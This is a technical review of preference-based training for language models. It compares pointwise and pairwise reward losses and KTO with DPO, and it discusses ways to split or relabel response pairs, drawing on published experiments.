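Researchers often call a loss on single responses pointwise and a loss on the difference between two responses pairwise, but "pointwise" can also describe a model that scores one response at a time. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chatbots in production, trains its pointwise reward model on whole pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, then uses it to score single responses during reinforcement learning. A developer who needs a reward for each response therefore doesn't have to split pairs to get one.

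Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, ask which loss is better when numerical ratings are available. They assume that a rating is the sum of a part the reward model can learn and an arbitrary baseline that depends only on the prompt. Suppose easy prompts get short answers and high ratings, and the reward model can't represent how easy a prompt is. If it is fitted to the ratings one at a time, it will learn to reward brevity. Fitting the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt avoids this mistake because the baseline cancels.

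Differences also have the drawback of containing little information when nearly all the responses to a prompt are alike. The ratings of those responses still show how they compare with responses to other prompts. Lee and colleagues prove that for linear reward models neither loss is always better. In their simulation, fitting the ratings led to better choices when there were no prompt baselines, but fitting the differences became better as the baselines grew.

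They also tested linear reward models on 1,000 real prompts with 1,000 responses each, using scores from three public reward models as the ratings. They measured regret, the reward lost by picking a response other than the best. With at least 64 rated responses per training prompt, fitting differences gave significantly lower regret for all three sources of ratings. With 512, regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower. This advantage may not carry over to preference datasets, which usually have two responses per prompt. The main argument for pointwise training does not carry over to them either, because a split label contains no information about how good the prompt's responses are in general.

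Pairwise training also helped in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies models that score each step of a chain of reasoning. The model accepted 67.3% of incorrect steps when trained with cross-entropy on single steps, and 61.8% when trained with a pairwise loss. With either loss, it accepted most incorrect steps, so it would be a poor guide for reinforcement learning.

A developer can also keep the pairs and add absolute labels. The reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a probability distribution over ratings. Training on pairs raises the chance that a rating drawn for the chosen response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response. Where annotators have also marked responses as good, normal or bad, training moves the probability into the matching range of ratings. Two good responses can then both score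 high while one still scores higher, which True and False labels cannot express. Across four model sizes, the extra labels raised average accuracy on three ranking benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points and lowered it on a fourth, RewardBench, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. Ranking benchmarks compare responses only within a prompt, so they can't measure the main benefit of the extra labels.

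## Are models trained on split data worse?

Models trained on split data are not consistently worse, at least on general benchmarks. KTO on split pairs has beaten DPO on whole pairs in some experiments and lost to it in others. But the two methods differ in their loss as well as their data format, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of splitting. Experiments that come closer to removing only the pairing found mostly small differences, some favoring split data and others favoring pairs. Most of this evidence dates from 2024 and comes from models with at most 30 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current models.

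### The 2024 results in KTO's favor

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr-β-SFT on UltraFeedback for one epoch in three ways: with DPO on whole pairs, with KTO on split pairs, and with KTO on only one response from each pair. The table includes the benchmarks from their ablations plus MMLU (exam questions), HumanEval (programming) and TydiQA (questions in several languages).

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | HumanEval | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
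|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO, both responses | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per pair | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 | 37.7 | 11.6 |

KTO's biggest lead over DPO was 13.5 points, on GSM8K. If the test had 200 questions, as the rounding of the scores suggests, KTO answered 27 more correctly, and the 95% margin of error is about 10 points. KTO was very probably better, but its true lead could be anywhere from 4 to 23 points. When KTO was trained on only one response per pair, its lead was 10 points, about the same as the margin of error. On TydiQA, KTO scored 5.3 points below DPO when trained on both responses and 1.2 points above when trained on one, a pattern that is hard to explain by splitting.

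DPO's results were oddly weak. It raised the starting model's GSM8K score by one point and lowered its BBH score by two, which largely explains KTO's lead. KTO also lost most of that lead in an ablation that gave it DPO's logarithmic curve, even though it still trained on split pairs.

The same paper reports a second comparison, using Mistral-7B and OpenAssistant, a public dataset of ranked conversations. GPT-4 and paid workers judged each model's answers against the dataset's preferred answers. The margins are 90% intervals.

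| Mistral-7B version | Win rate, GPT-4 | Win rate, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 52.5% ± 3.7 | |
| DPO | 60.0% ± 3.7 | 62.1% ± 5.7 |
| KTO, all responses | 65.2% ± 3.6 | 72.9% ± 5.3 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 63.1% ± 3.6 | |

With GPT-4 as the judge, the intervals for DPO and both versions of KTO overlap. Assuming the win rates are independent, KTO leads DPO by 5 ± 5 points with all responses and by 3 ± 5 points with one response per prompt. Human judges preferred KTO by a wider margin of 11 ± 8 points, which is significant at the 5% level. They compared 214 answers from each model and skipped prompts that needed expertise, such as coding. Individual human judges agreed with GPT-4 on only about two-thirds of the answers, so the size of KTO's lead may depend on the judge.

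Ethayarajh and colleagues also compared KTO and DPO on the seven Pythia and Llama models from their offline PPO experiments. When supervised fine-tuning came first, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without it, KTO was better on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

### Removing partners from the data

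KTO doesn't need both halves of a pair in its training set. Keeping only one response per prompt in OpenAssistant, where many prompts have several, removed 72% of the data but lowered KTO's win rate by only 2 points, well within the margin of error.

KTO's loss never uses the link between a response and the other response in its pair, so there was little reason to expect a large effect. For the same reason, the experiment can't measure what a model would have learned from that link. A better experiment would hold the amount of data fixed, for example by comparing KTO on 30,000 complete pairs with KTO on 60,000 responses from 60,000 different pairs.

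In another experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded up to 90% of the desirable responses before training Llama-7B. Discarding 90% turns 100 pairs into 10 desirable responses and 100 undesirable ones, most of which have no partner. To compensate, they gave each desirable response 13.33 times the weight of an undesirable one, so the desirable responses had a third more weight in total. KTO trained on this data still did at least as well as DPO trained on the complete pairs. But DPO was easy to match, since no method improved much on supervised fine-tuning at this model size.

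Jindal and colleagues ran a similar test on a diffusion language model in 2025, reweighting the two pools to count equally. Removing desirable responses hurt the model much more than removing undesirable ones. The two results are compatible because a model can perform much worse than it would with full KTO training and still beat a weak DPO baseline. The Llama result therefore doesn't show that desirable examples are dispensable.

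### Results that point the other way

Jung and colleagues trained StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B on HH and on UltraFeedback, after fine-tuning each model on the chosen responses. They used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' responses with those of the models that had only been fine-tuned. On HH, KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO did. Jung and colleagues give no margins of error.

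KTO's shortfall more likely came from its loss or its settings than from splitting. In the same experiment, cross-entropy with BCO's reward shift used the same split rows as KTO and beat DPO in two of the four combinations, StableLM on HH and Mistral on UltraFeedback. The split rows therefore held enough information for a method to match DPO on this measure.

Melnyk and colleagues compared DPO and KTO on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained all five on UltraFeedback, the dataset on which KTO had its 13.5-point lead in GSM8K. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the AlpacaEval answers.

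| Starting model | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, KTO | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlinite-7B | 36.8 | 35.7 | 52.0 | 53.9 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 17.9 | 12.6 | 66.7 | 66.3 |
| Starling-LM-7B-alpha | 28.6 | 27.2 | 69.8 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.1 | 28.5 | 77.9 | 77.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 28.8 | 27.4 | 42.0 | 41.7 |

KTO scored lower than DPO on AlpacaEval for every model. On GSM8K, KTO ranged from 0.4 points below DPO to 1.9 points above it. The evaluations differed in that Ethayarajh and colleagues put eight worked examples in each GSM8K prompt and Melnyk and colleagues used none. Even so, if KTO had a general advantage of 13.5 points, it should have beaten DPO by more on five other models trained on the same data.

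Melnyk and colleagues repeated the training and evaluation of Merlinite four times with different random seeds. DPO averaged 39.2 on AlpacaEval with a standard deviation of 2.4, and KTO averaged 33.8 with a standard deviation of 1.2. The 5.4-point gap is too large to be just variation between runs.

Which method does better also depends on how the pairs were made. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets of about 30,000 pairs from the same prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each. In the first, both responses came from other models. In the second, both came from Llama itself, and GPT-4-turbo picked the better one. In the third, GPT-4-turbo lightly revised Llama's answer, and the revision became the chosen response. In the fourth, GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen response from scratch.

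They measured the change in score on MixEval-Hard, a collection of hard questions with known answers, after each of 18 epochs. The table shows the average change, in points, on the June and August 2024 versions of the test. APO-zero is the loss that resembles KTO but fixes the reference point at zero.

| Responses in each pair | DPO, whole pairs | KTO, split | APO-zero, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from other models | −0.7, 2.9 | −2.7, 1.3 | −3.7, 0.7 |
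| Both from Llama | 0.6, 2.7 | 1.3, 2.7 | 1.3, 3.9 |
| Llama's answer and its revision | −1.7, 2.8 | 1.5, 4.1 | −1.5, 1.1 |
| Llama's answer and GPT-4-turbo's | −6.9, −4.4 | −4.7, −1.2 | −4.6, 0.5 |

KTO did worse than DPO on answers from other models, about as well on Llama's own answers, and better on the other two datasets. KTO did better than APO-zero, the other loss for split rows, on the first and third datasets but worse on the second and fourth.

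The result for other models' answers makes sense, because most of the winners came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. KTO and APO-zero train the model to make those winners more likely, which DPO need not do. Keeping the pairs whole probably helped on this dataset. But any loss that uses whole pairs to make winners more likely would have had the same problem, and APO-zero on whole pairs also averaged below DPO.

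### Why the comparisons disagree

Ethayarajh and colleagues report that results depend more on the learning rate than on any other setting. KTO usually needs a higher rate than DPO, but researchers comparing them often gave both methods the same one: $5 \times 10^{-7}$ in the KTO paper, $10^{-6}$ in Jung and colleagues' experiments and $2 \times 10^{-7}$ in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues'. A shared rate can suit one loss and leave the other undertrained. This may explain part of KTO's shortfall on HH, but it can't easily explain KTO's lead on GSM8K, since the shared rate there was DPO's default.

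Splitting each pair into two rows also doubles the number of updates at the same batch size. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs, so with a batch size of 32, DPO makes about 1,900 updates per epoch, while KTO makes about 3,800 on 122,000 rows. The version with one response per pair makes as many updates as DPO and still scored 10 points higher on GSM8K, so extra updates can't be the whole explanation. In *Humanline*, Liu and colleagues removed this difference by doubling KTO's batch size.

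Response length can favor either method. Language models used as judges tend to prefer longer answers, which probably helps DPO on AlpacaEval. In Jung and colleagues' later runs with Llama-3.2-3B, KTO's answers were about 9% shorter than DPO's. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found a much larger gap on the pairs with revised answers, where DPO lengthened Llama's responses by 966 characters on average, compared with 160 for KTO on whole pairs.

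In the Llama experiments, models trained with DPO but without supervised fine-tuning rambled and invented further turns of the conversation. The extra length hurt DPO because Ethayarajh and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to consider conciseness when judging responses. KTO kept responses at roughly their original length, so its significant wins at 7 and 30 billion parameters partly reflect the DPO models' failure to stop writing. A round of supervised fine-tuning fixes that problem without any change to the preference data.

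Prior fine-tuning can matter more than the choice of method. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' recommended settings for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, KTO scored 32.4 on BBH with supervised fine-tuning first and 20.4 without it. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval score was lower with fine-tuning, at 13.0 compared with 16.6. The two runs used different values of $\beta$, so fine-tuning may not account for all of the difference. Still, the 12-point difference on BBH is larger than most of the gaps between KTO and DPO in this section.

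### Keeping the loss and removing the pairing

AOT has one version for whole pairs and one for split rows, so comparing the two is a better test of splitting than comparing KTO with DPO. Melnyk and colleagues ran both versions on complete UltraFeedback pairs. Each cell below gives the paired score, then the unpaired score. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and the last four columns test science knowledge, common sense and general knowledge.

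| Starting model | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlinite-7B | 44.3 / 48.4 | 53.1 / 51.8 | 50.8 / 51.1 | 82.5 / 82.5 | 66.1 / 66.2 | 62.9 / 62.8 | 74.4 / 74.4 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 24.4 / 22.5 | 66.6 / 65.7 | 50.6 / 50.5 | 84.1 / 84.2 | 66.1 / 66.0 | 61.0 / 61.0 | 74.9 / 74.8 |
| Starling-LM-7B-alpha | 30.4 / 34.4 | 69.0 / 68.5 | 45.5 / 47.0 | 84.3 / 85.1 | 66.9 / 67.4 | 61.4 / 61.5 | 72.6 / 72.3 |
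| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.6 / 35.8 | 78.0 / 77.5 | 47.7 / 47.8 | 81.7 / 81.8 | 59.4 / 59.4 | 64.1 / 64.0 | 72.6 / 72.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 32.8 / 34.3 | 41.9 / 41.9 | 62.7 / 63.0 | 81.6 / 81.7 | 67.6 / 67.6 | 58.9 / 59.1 | 74.3 / 74.4 |

On AlpacaEval, the unpaired version won on four of the five models and led by an average of 2 points across all five. It also led when GPT-4 judged the Merlinite models, 31.3 to 29.9. These are single runs, and some of the lead is probably luck. Over four repeated runs with Merlinite, the unpaired version averaged 48.1 with a standard deviation of 0.35, and the paired version averaged 46.8 with a standard deviation of 1.48. The lead shrank from 4.1 points to 1.3, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 3.6.

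On GSM8K, by contrast, the paired version did slightly better. It was ahead on four models and tied on the fifth, with an average lead of 0.6 points. With a different sorting routine, its lead on Merlinite was 2.9 points. It's plausible that unpaired training is slightly worse for maths, where an answer is right or wrong only for its own question and matching it with an answer to a different question teaches the model less. But these gaps are small, and Melnyk and colleagues don't report repeated runs for GSM8K. On the last four benchmarks, the two versions never differ by more than 0.8 points.

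Even this comparison changes more than the pairing, because only paired AOT measures the trained model's margins against the reference model's. Paired AOT also makes less use of individual pairs than DPO does. A cleaner experiment would train DPO twice on the same rows, once with the original pairs and once with the rejected responses shuffled among prompts. This would keep the loss, responses and number of updates the same.

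D'Oosterlinck and colleagues ran KTO and APO-zero on both whole pairs and split rows. Both losses have a separate term for each response, so splitting a pair doesn't change APO-zero's terms. It can slightly change KTO's, because KTO's reference point depends on the batch. The table shows how much the average MixEval-Hard score changed after splitting, again for the June and August versions.

| Responses in each pair | KTO | APO-zero |
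|---|---|---|
| Both from other models | +0.2, +0.1 | −1.7, −0.6 |
| Both from Llama | +1.8, +1.6 | +1.3, +1.7 |
| Llama's answer and its revision | +0.7, +1.2 | −4.4, −3.3 |
| Llama's answer and GPT-4-turbo's | +0.5, −1.7 | −1.9, +2.5 |

KTO did better after splitting in seven of the eight comparisons, and APO-zero did worse in five. APO-zero's score changed by as much as 4.4 points even though its loss on every response was the same. APO-zero doesn't use information about which responses were paired in either format, so losing that information can't be the cause. A likely cause is the number of updates, which splitting probably doubled. The batch size was 16 in both formats, so each update probably used half as many responses after splitting. Random variation between runs may explain some of the rest. A gap of 2 or 3 points between a paired and an unpaired method is therefore weak evidence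 about pairing, unless the researchers matched the number of updates and repeated the runs.

### Experiments since 2025

Split labels have recently been used to train diffusion language models. Jindal and colleagues split the 61,100 training pairs in a version of UltraFeedback and trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct with their variant of KTO. On 2,000 test prompts, the trained model had a 62.3% win rate against the original, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge (90% interval 60.9% to 63.7%). With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the win rate was 62.2%. On a smaller dataset of split pairs, kto-mix-14k, the win rate was 65.9%.

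Split pairs clearly can improve such a model, but whole pairs might have improved it more. The nearest comparison is LLaDA-1.5, which its developers trained with a DPO-style loss on about 350,000 pairs. It beat the original model 60.3% of the time on the UltraFeedback prompts and 57.2% on the kto-mix-14k prompts. Jindal and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't like-for-like, because the datasets differ in size and content. Their own models also had the advantage of being tested on prompts from the same collections as their training data.

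Their judges also compared the datasets' original responses with LLaDA's own answers. The responses labeled undesirable won 47.3% of comparisons on kto-mix-14k and 40.0% on UltraFeedback, so training on them lowers the probability of many responses about as good as the model's own. The model still improved, perhaps partly because the desirable responses were clearly better, winning 70.1% and 61.6% of comparisons, respectively.

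Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, compare each response with a learned anchor that depends on the prompt, instead of with a paired response. They test the method on Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B against baselines that include DPO and KTO, and describe it as competitive without strictly paired data. They also rebuilt the training data so that each prompt had one winning response and three losing ones. This is a sensible use of unpaired training, since a dataset of pairs would normally drop two of the losing responses, but any difference from methods trained on single pairs could also be due to the amount of data.

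### Harmlessness and truthfulness

None of these experiments reports a separate score for harmlessness. Ethayarajh and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a single verdict on their Pythia and Llama models that combined harmlessness, helpfulness and conciseness. A model could therefore win more often while becoming less safe, if its answers also became more helpful.

The HH results are more surprising in this respect because part of that dataset is meant to teach harmlessness. Jung and colleagues told their judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, but didn't mention harm. A judge following those instructions could rate a detailed answer to a dangerous question above a refusal. KTO's smaller gain on HH is therefore evidence about general quality, and KTO could even have done better on safety.

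Melnyk and colleagues measured truthfulness directly with TruthfulQA. Removing the pairing from AOT raised scores by 0.4 points on average, and only Starling's score changed by more than 0.3. KTO scored one point lower than DPO on average, ranging from 3.2 points below it to 0.9 above. DPO, KTO and both versions of AOT all improved on the starting models. Merlinite, for example, rose from 42.0 to between 48.7 and 51.1, depending on the method.

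The choice of loss made a much larger difference on safety data. Melnyk and colleagues also trained Merlinite on single responses from a dataset by the PKU-SafeRLHF team, after sorting the responses by total score. With the same labels and no pairs, unpaired AOT raised the TruthfulQA score from 42.0 to 56.3, while KTO raised it only to 43.5. On the HelpSteer data, sorted the same way, unpaired AOT reached 45.6 and KTO reached 45.0.

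Jindal and colleagues tested performance in maths, programming, science, common sense and general knowledge after training on split UltraFeedback. The score on GSM8K, the maths benchmark, rose by 3.3 points, and the other four scores changed by less than one point. Two other studies, by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues and by Wang, Jia and colleagues, also used only general benchmarks.

Splitting seems most likely to do harm in safety training, because it labels an unsafe response as good whenever that response was preferred to a worse one. To measure this harm, researchers would have to train one model on intact safety pairs and another on the same pairs after splitting, then compare how often each gives a harmful answer.

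## How can pairs be split with less loss, and when should they be kept?

Ethayarajh and colleagues expected a less naive way of splitting pairs to work better. The options depend on what a dataset includes besides the winner of each pair. Some datasets include a rating for every response, and others include several comparisons of the same response.

### Labelling by rating

If each response has a rating, a developer can label it by its own score rather than by whether it won its pair. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest labeling responses above some cutoff desirable and those below it undesirable, and giving more weight to extreme scores. A stricter method uses two cutoffs and drops responses that score between them.

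The table applies these methods to five pairs of responses rated from 1 to 10. The strict method labels responses rated 7 or more as desirable and those rated 4 or less as undesirable. The last column uses a single cutoff of 5.5 and weights each response by how far its rating is from the cutoff.

| Pair | Ratings of chosen and rejected | Naive split | Cutoffs at 7 and 4 | Cutoff at 5.5, with weights |
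|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 7 | True, False | True, True | True 3.5, True 1.5 |
| B | 8, 3 | True, False | True, False | True 2.5, False 2.5 |
| C | 6, 5 | True, False | dropped, dropped | True 0.5, False 0.5 |
| D | 4, 2 | True, False | False, False | False 1.5, False 3.5 |
| E | 7, 4 | True, False | True, False | True 1.5, False 1.5 |

The naive split produces ten rows. Applying the two cutoffs changes the labels of A's rejected response and D's chosen response and drops both responses in pair C, which leaves eight rows. A developer could instead keep only B and E, the pairs with one response on each side of the cutoffs, which leaves four rows and changes no labels.

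After relabelling, the 9 and the 7 in pair A have the same label, so the model can't learn which is better. The pools also no longer share all their prompts, since A's prompt appears only among the desirable rows and D's only among the undesirable ones. Density-ratio weights can't correct this mismatch.

The right cutoff also depends on the grader. Bansal and colleagues found that people often gave responses the top score of 7, while GPT-3.5 did so less than 5% of the time. If a dataset has no ratings, a developer who knows the share of good responses can instead use the corrected risk for mixed pools.

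Developers who are still collecting data can ask annotators whether both responses are good or both are bad, which a simple preference doesn't record. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, listeners choose between "Model A", "Model B", "Both Good" and "Both Bad". The last two answers convert directly into two True rows and two False rows, respectively.

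### A test of strict cutoffs

In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) had Mistral-7B write 54,236 responses. Three copies of another model scored them for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. A response counted as desirable only if all three scores were at least 7, and as undesirable only if all three were at most 4. A limit on score variance removed responses the graders disagreed about, and a fourth copy subtracted up to 0.15 points for flaws. Only 1,871 responses passed, 951 of them desirable.

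The table shows scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o grades conversations from 1 to 10, and length-controlled win rates against an old OpenAI model.

| Training | Amount of data | MT-Bench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.41 | 93.2% |
| KTO, ordinary preference data | 20,000 rows | 7.25 | 91.8% |
| KTO, cutoffs without the variance limit | 4,297 rows | 7.24 | 92.1% |
| KTO, full filter | 1,871 rows | 7.50 | 95.5% |
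| DPO, ordinary preference data | 10,000 pairs | 7.08 | 92.4% |
| DPO, pairs formed from the filtered rows | 742 pairs | 7.35 | 93.2% |

The full filter beat the naive split with less than a tenth of the rows. But the filtered responses came from Mistral itself, so the responses changed as well as the labels. DPO gained 0.27 points on MT-Bench from the filtered data and KTO gained 0.25, which suggests that better data helped whole pairs just as much as split labels.

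Some of the ablations are puzzling. Without the variance limit, KTO did no better than with the naive split. The limit removed more than half the rows, but it should have removed few, because three scores between 7 and 10 can't vary much. The looser version may have applied the cutoffs differently. Removing the fourth grader added only 172 rows but lowered the MT-Bench score to 7.24, a surprisingly large effect for a penalty of at most 0.15 points.

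Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.80 on MT-Bench after training with the filter, 7.68 after KTO on ordinary preference data, and 7.85 before either. Liu and colleagues got better results from splitting best-and-worst pairs than from using thresholds. Thresholds are therefore worth trying, but they don't reliably beat the naive split.

### Keeping degrees of preference

Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025), in *DPL*, object that binary labels discard how good each response is and how strongly the judge prefers one to the other. They report that about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs have equal ratings. Their method, Diverse Preference Learning, keeps the pairs and combines three losses. One raises the chosen response, one increases its lead over the rejected response, and one lowers the rejected response. The ratings determine the weight of each loss:

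| Ratings of the two responses | Raise chosen | Increase lead | Lower rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at least 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 7, and from 4 up to 7 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| At least 7, and below 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both from 4 up to 7 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| From 4 up to 7, and below 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Both below 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For pair A, with ratings of 9 and 7, the method raises the probability of the response rated 9 and leaves the other alone, which avoids punishing a good response. But the method is still fairly coarse, because it ignores the comparison whenever both responses fall in the same band.

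Nath and colleagues trained Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o rate answers from six trained models side by side. The better version of their method won 21.3% of the time, and KTO won 17.1%. A second version, with the same weights but a different formula for the reward, won 17.7%. Changing the formula made a difference of 3.6 points, almost as large as the 4.2-point gap between the better version and KTO, so the experiment gives little evidence about the value of finer labels.

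Dropping equally rated pairs probably lowers performance only slightly. When Nath and colleagues dropped them, the better version's win rate against KTO, as scored by a reward model, fell from 60.5% to 59.9%.

### Labelling by record of wins

If a response appears in several pairs, the naive split can label it both True and False. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues faced this problem when they adapted KTO to models that generate images from text, in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024). Their method, Diffusion-KTO, labels an image desirable if anyone ever preferred it and undesirable otherwise.

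They used Pick-a-Pic v2, a public dataset of image comparisons. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) counts 959,040 pairs in the training set but only 1,029,802 distinct combinations of prompt and image, so an image appears in nearly two pairs on average. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that images repeat because the website replaces only the image the user rejects, then pairs the winner with the new one.

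Suppose image A beats B and C, then loses to D, which then beats E. The naive split turns these four comparisons into eight rows, labelling A True twice and False once. Diffusion-KTO produces five rows, labelling A and D desirable and B, C and E undesirable.

Under this process an image is removed once it loses, so except for ties, the rule labels each image by whether it won its first comparison. The label still depends on the opponent. C might be better than B, but it had to face an image that had already won. Because winners stay and losers leave, the pools are also unequal, with 237,530 desirable images and 690,538 undesirable ones.

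In other datasets, the rule would favor responses that judges saw often. A response that wins 30% of its comparisons has a 30% chance of a desirable label after one comparison and an 83% chance after five. Labeling by win rate would be fairer, or by Bradley-Terry score if opponents differed in quality. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) avoids labels by regrouping the images by prompt and training on lists of images with scores. This is possible because the roughly one million entries share about 59,000 prompts.

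Human judges preferred Diffusion-KTO's images to those of Diffusion-DPO, which trains on whole pairs, 69% of the time. The margin of error is about 9 points if the study's 300 judgments were spread evenly over the three rival models. Li and colleagues compared their model with a released Diffusion-DPO model instead of training both under the same conditions, so we can't tell whether the labels caused the win. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) later reported higher rewards for its own methods than for either Diffusion-KTO or Diffusion-DPO.

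### Using pairs to label single responses

A developer may have a few hundred pairs and thousands of unlabeled responses. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, SSPO, that uses the pairs to label the other responses. SSPO keeps the pairs whole and trains on them with a DPO-like loss, whose reward is the average log-probability per token. It then estimates how the rewards of chosen and rejected responses are distributed and finds the threshold that would misclassify the fewest responses. Unlabeled responses above the threshold count as winners and those below it as losers.

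SSPO recalculates the threshold as the model changes. Training starts with almost all the weight on the pairs. That weight then falls, but never below the pairs' share of the data.

Under the conditions of the theorem behind SSPO, a threshold can separate every chosen response from every rejected one with high probability. For 611 pairs and 95% confidence, the theorem requires the average rewards of the two groups to be about nine standard deviations apart (measured by its bound on the spread). Real pools overlap far more than that, so the threshold will mislabel some responses, and the evidence for SSPO has to come from experiments.

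Lee and colleagues trained models on 1% or 10% of UltraFeedback (611 or 6,113 pairs). SSPO also used 20,786 single responses from UltraChat, a dataset of model-written conversations. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral-7B, 1% of pairs | Mistral-7B, 10% | Llama-3-8B, 1% | Llama-3-8B, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0% | 18.0% | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| KTO | 16.4% | 18.8% | 14.4% | 16.7% |
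| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% | 14.8% | 20.7% |

The gain is large on Mistral and negligible on Llama with 1% of the pairs. DPO and KTO didn't get the extra responses, so the table shows the combined effect of those responses and SSPO's loss. A control that labelled every extra response desirable would show whether the threshold matters. The schedule seems to matter little, since Mistral still reached 26.0% with 1% of the pairs when the two kinds of data had equal fixed weights.

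### Weighting unequal pools

Cutoffs and win records usually leave more rows with one label than the other. For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that satisfy

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones and $\lambda_U = 1$, $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15. The desirable pool then has between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable pool.

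They chose this range by experiment and think it works because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest a ratio below 1 may work better. Their own ablation gives the range only mixed support. With pools of equal size, $\lambda_D = 1.33$ is inside the range and $\lambda_D = 0.75$ is outside it, but the two settings tied on GSM8K, and $\lambda_D = 0.75$ scored 5.2 points higher on BBH.

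Diffusion-KTO went well beyond the range by drawing 80% of its training examples from the desirable pool, a ratio of 4 to 1, so each desirable image counted about 11.6 times as much as an undesirable one. The rule would have given a factor between 2.9 and 4.4.

### Checks before training

A developer can start by measuring how much the scores in the two pools overlap, rating a sample if necessary. In the five-pair example, the best single cutoff fails to reproduce two of the ten naive labels, those for the 7 in pair A and the 4 in pair D. If the best cutoff does little better than guessing, the labels carry almost no information about absolute quality, and it is better to keep the pairs whole or relabel them.

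Prompt overlap is the share of prompts that occur in both pools. It is 100% after a naive split. In the example, strict cutoffs reduce it to 50% (two of the four remaining prompts).

A related test is to train a classifier to predict the label from the prompt alone. On complete split pairs it must score exactly 50%, because it makes the same prediction for both rows of a pair. After the strict cutoffs in the example, it could get six of eight labels right. For the chatbot that writes well and codes badly, it would get 80% right by recognizing the topic. Both rows of a pair should be in the training data or both in the test data. Otherwise a classifier that memorizes prompts will predict the wrong label for every partner and score below 50%, which can hide a real imbalance.

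The developer should also check whether preferred and rejected responses differ in length or other superficial features. Bansal and colleagues found no noticeable difference in length in their data. But according to *RM-R1* (2025), in about 30% of Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a widely used reward-modelling dataset, every rejected response contained a formatting marker that no chosen response had. A model could learn to rely on the marker instead of the answer's quality, whether or not the developer split the pairs.

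Averages over the whole dataset can hide such shortcuts. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a feature may be associated with the chosen response in one domain and the rejected response in another, so that the differences cancel overall. A model that recognizes the domain can still exploit both associations. Lengths and formatting therefore need checking separately for maths, code and conversation.

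### When to keep the pairs

Clean, consistent comparisons are a reason to keep pairs whole. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend DPO for preferences with little noise and few cycles, because KTO may underfit them. They base this advice on their theory, not on an experiment that varied the amount of noise.

The case for keeping pairs whole is also good when both responses are good, since a naive split teaches the model to avoid one of them. But keeping a pair whole doesn't help if the preference between its responses is arbitrary. *SeaPO* (2025) used data in which both responses could be correct, and found that DPO's results were slightly volatile while KTO's improved modestly. Deliberately adding errors to the rejected responses raised DPO's results by almost 4 points, and KTO did better still. Fixing the pairs seems to have mattered more than whether they were split.

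Small differences in quality are hard to recover from ratings. Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and direct comparisons disagreed mostly when the two responses seemed close in quality. They also trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, and used each to pick the best of several responses. When people compared the chosen responses with reference answers, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained one. Comparisons therefore seem preferable if users will judge the model by comparing it with others.

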